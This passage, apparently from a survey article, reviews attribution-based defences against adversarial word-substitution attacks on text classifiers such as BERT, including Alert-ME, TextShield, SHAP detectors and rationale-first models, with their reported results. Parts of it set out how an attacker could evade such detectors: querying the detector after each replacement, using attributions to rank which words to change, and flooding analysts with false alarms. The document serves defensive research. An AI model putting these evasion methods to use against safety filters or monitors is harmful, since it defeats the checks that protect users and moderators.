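*Alert-ME* (Sabir, Gao and colleagues, 2023) also tries to undo the attack. Its system detects altered texts from the distribution of attention weights and their gradients, and from how common the words are. One of these measures, which the paper calls "integrated gradients", adds up attention gradients over the layers and is not the path method described earlier. If the detector flags a text, a second model identifies suspicious words using their attention scores, their rarity and the effect of masking them. The system then tries replacements from a thesaurus, a word-vector table and BERT until the label changes and the detector no longer flags the text. If that fails, it alerts a human analyst and lists the suspicious words and the replacements it tried.

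The detector averaged 89.7% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on altered and unaltered texts) across four datasets and two classifiers. It also worked on attacks it had not been trained on, with a median accuracy of 95.5% against TextFooler. Balanced accuracy was lower for finding the individual altered words, between 68% and 76%. The whole process averaged 6.94 seconds per text, most of it spent on replacements.

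False alarms are a serious problem. The detector flagged 8% to 17.5% of unaltered texts in the main tests. In a later test on IMDB, it flagged 10.2% of unaltered reviews and 82.4% of those altered by TextFooler. At those rates, if an attacker altered 100 of 10,000 reviews, the system would flag about 82 altered reviews and 1,010 unaltered ones. Analysts would see few of these, because the system sent at most 0.8% of texts to analysts and handled the rest itself. But it handles a false alarm by rewriting the unaltered text, and in another test only 69% of the unaltered texts it flagged ended up with the right label.

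In the same IMDB test, the reported accuracy on the altered reviews was 95.4% even though the detector missed 17.6% of them, presumably because many of the missed reviews had not fooled the classifier in the first place. Sabir and colleagues have not yet tested whether analysts find the alerts useful.

*ExplainableGuard* (2025) uses a language model to clean the text and explain each correction in words. People rated the explanations, but their ratings measure only how plausible the explanations seemed. In one explanation, the model describes "gaol" as a deliberate misspelling and a homophone of "goal". "Gaol" is an old spelling of "jail" and is pronounced the same way. The correction may have been right, but the stated reason is partly wrong, and the model could not have determined whether the misspelling was deliberate.

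### Earlier detectors

In *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) had already used attributions to detect attacks, training simple models to recognise altered texts from their Shapley values. On news, the values for unaltered texts formed four clusters, one per label, while most altered texts fell into a single separate cluster. The best detectors' F1 scores ranged from 0.77 on one-sentence film reviews to 0.96 on IMDB. These scores are for a single attack, PWWS, on an LSTM.

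The detectors transferred poorly between datasets. The four combinations tested scored 0.42, 0.56, 0.66 and 0.71, while flagging every text would again score about 0.67. Huber and colleagues expected the detectors to be weak against paraphrases and negations. Shapley values were also slow to compute for larger classifiers. Sabir and colleagues found that computing them took about 18 seconds per text, compared with less than 0.2 seconds for Alert-ME's features.

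*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines four detectors, each using a different gradient-based attribution, into an ensemble. When the ensemble flags a text, a corrector replaces the highest-scoring words with their most common synonyms. This raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler from 28.0% to 86.5%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.3% to 88.3%. Removing any one detector lowered accuracy on altered news by 2.5 to 8.9 points, so the attributions contained partly different information. Detection was weaker against attacks on whole sentences, with F1 scores of 77 to 81, compared to 90 to 98 for word replacement.

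### If the attacker knows the explainer

Most of these results come from texts that an attack program altered to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector needs a text that fools the classifier and also has normal-looking attributions. Tuck and Verma don't report testing GPS against such an attacker. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could reject any replacement whose masking moves the embedding unusually far, and it is unclear how many attacks would still succeed.

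Sabir and colleagues tested attackers who know the defence. They modified three attack programs to accept a replacement only if the attention weights and gradients stayed close to those of the original text. The modified attacks often fooled the classifier and escaped detection less than 14% of the time. But the ordinary attacks sometimes did better, reaching 36% for TextFooler against RoBERTa on news. An attacker who knew the defence could still use the ordinary attack, so the modified version cannot be the worst case.

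The modified attacks also had the wrong goal, because they tried to stay close to the original text, which Alert-ME's detector never receives when it is in use. A stronger attack would query the detector after each replacement and keep the changes that make it less likely to flag the text. The results therefore don't show whether Alert-ME can withstand an adaptive attack.

Other research gives reason for doubt, because attributions are easy to manipulate. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) introduced another attack, which makes small changes to a text that alter its attributions but not its label. It often worked even when the attacker knew neither the classifier nor the explanation method. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) used language models to make such changes more fluent. These attacks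 keep the label, so they do not show that a detector would miss a successful evasion. But they might let an attacker overwhelm analysts with false alarms on harmless texts.

EnsembleSHAP is the only one of these methods with a guarantee. An attacker can change the votes only on masked copies that contain an altered word. To change the winning label, the attacker has to win votes on those copies, which raises the altered words' scores for the new label. Wang and Jia use this to prove that if an attack with a limited number of changes succeeds, at least a certain number of the altered words must appear in the list of highest-ranked words. The guaranteed share rises as the list gets longer and falls as the attacker is allowed to change more words. A moderator can't tell from the guarantee which words on the list were altered, or whether there was an attack at all, and it applies only to votes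 over masked copies.

### Choosing a rationale first

A model that must choose an extract of the text as its rationale before classifying might resist attacks without a separate detector, because it can leave an inserted sentence out of the rationale. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this by adding a misleading sentence to each text, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive beer review. They compared an ordinary BERT model with two rationale-first models, VIB and SPECTRA. FEVER is a fact-checking task, and SQuAD and MultiRC are question-answering tasks. The table gives F1 scores for SQuAD and accuracy for the other tasks, before and after the attack.

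| Task | Ordinary model | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |

The rationale-first models' scores fell less under attack than the ordinary model's on four of the five tasks, but a smaller drop did not always mean a better score. On SQuAD, their scores before the attack were so much lower that the ordinary model still had the highest score after it, and on MultiRC the difference was negligible. The clearest improvement was on beer reviews, where both were about 30 points more accurate than the ordinary model under attack.

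On hotel reviews, which were about cleanliness, they failed badly, and SPECTRA did little better than guessing. When the inserted sentence called the writer's car "dirty" or "clean", VIB included that adjective in its rationale 98.5% of the time. With "old" or "new", it did so half the time. In the beer reviews, it picked the adjective in the sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. The models had apparently learned to select words typical of the task regardless of what those words described.

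The position of the inserted sentence also mattered. VIB's score on SQuAD fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence came last, but to 40.9 when it came first.

Training on rationales that people had marked made VIB less robust. Its drop in accuracy under attack on FEVER grew from 5.2 to 8.8 points. On MultiRC, the trained version chose more of the sentences that people had marked, but the share of inserted sentences it chose also rose, from 35.8% to 58.7%. More plausible rationales on ordinary texts therefore did not protect the model. Chen and colleagues had more success with a simpler remedy, inserting random Wikipedia sentences into the training texts and teaching the model to leave them out of its rationales. This raised VIB's accuracy on FEVER under attack from 82.6% to 87.0%, even though the Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to the claims.

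All the inserted sentences were fixed before the test. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out stronger attacks that use gradients, which they expected to break every model. An attacker who can see the rationale also gets direct feedback on whether the model has picked up the inserted sentence.

### What attributions give away

Attributions can help attackers as well as defenders. Shen and colleagues show that an attack that follows gradients most often changes the words with the largest gradient scores. Their corrector uses this to guess which words an attacker has changed, but an attacker can use the same scores to choose which words to change first. A filter that shows senders a full attribution therefore saves an attacker the queries needed to rank the words.

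An operator can give full attributions to moderators and auditors and tell the sender only which rule the message broke. This makes a mistaken decision harder to appeal, because the sender can't see which words caused it. It also offers limited protection, since anyone who can query the filter often enough, or who has a similar model, can estimate the attributions.
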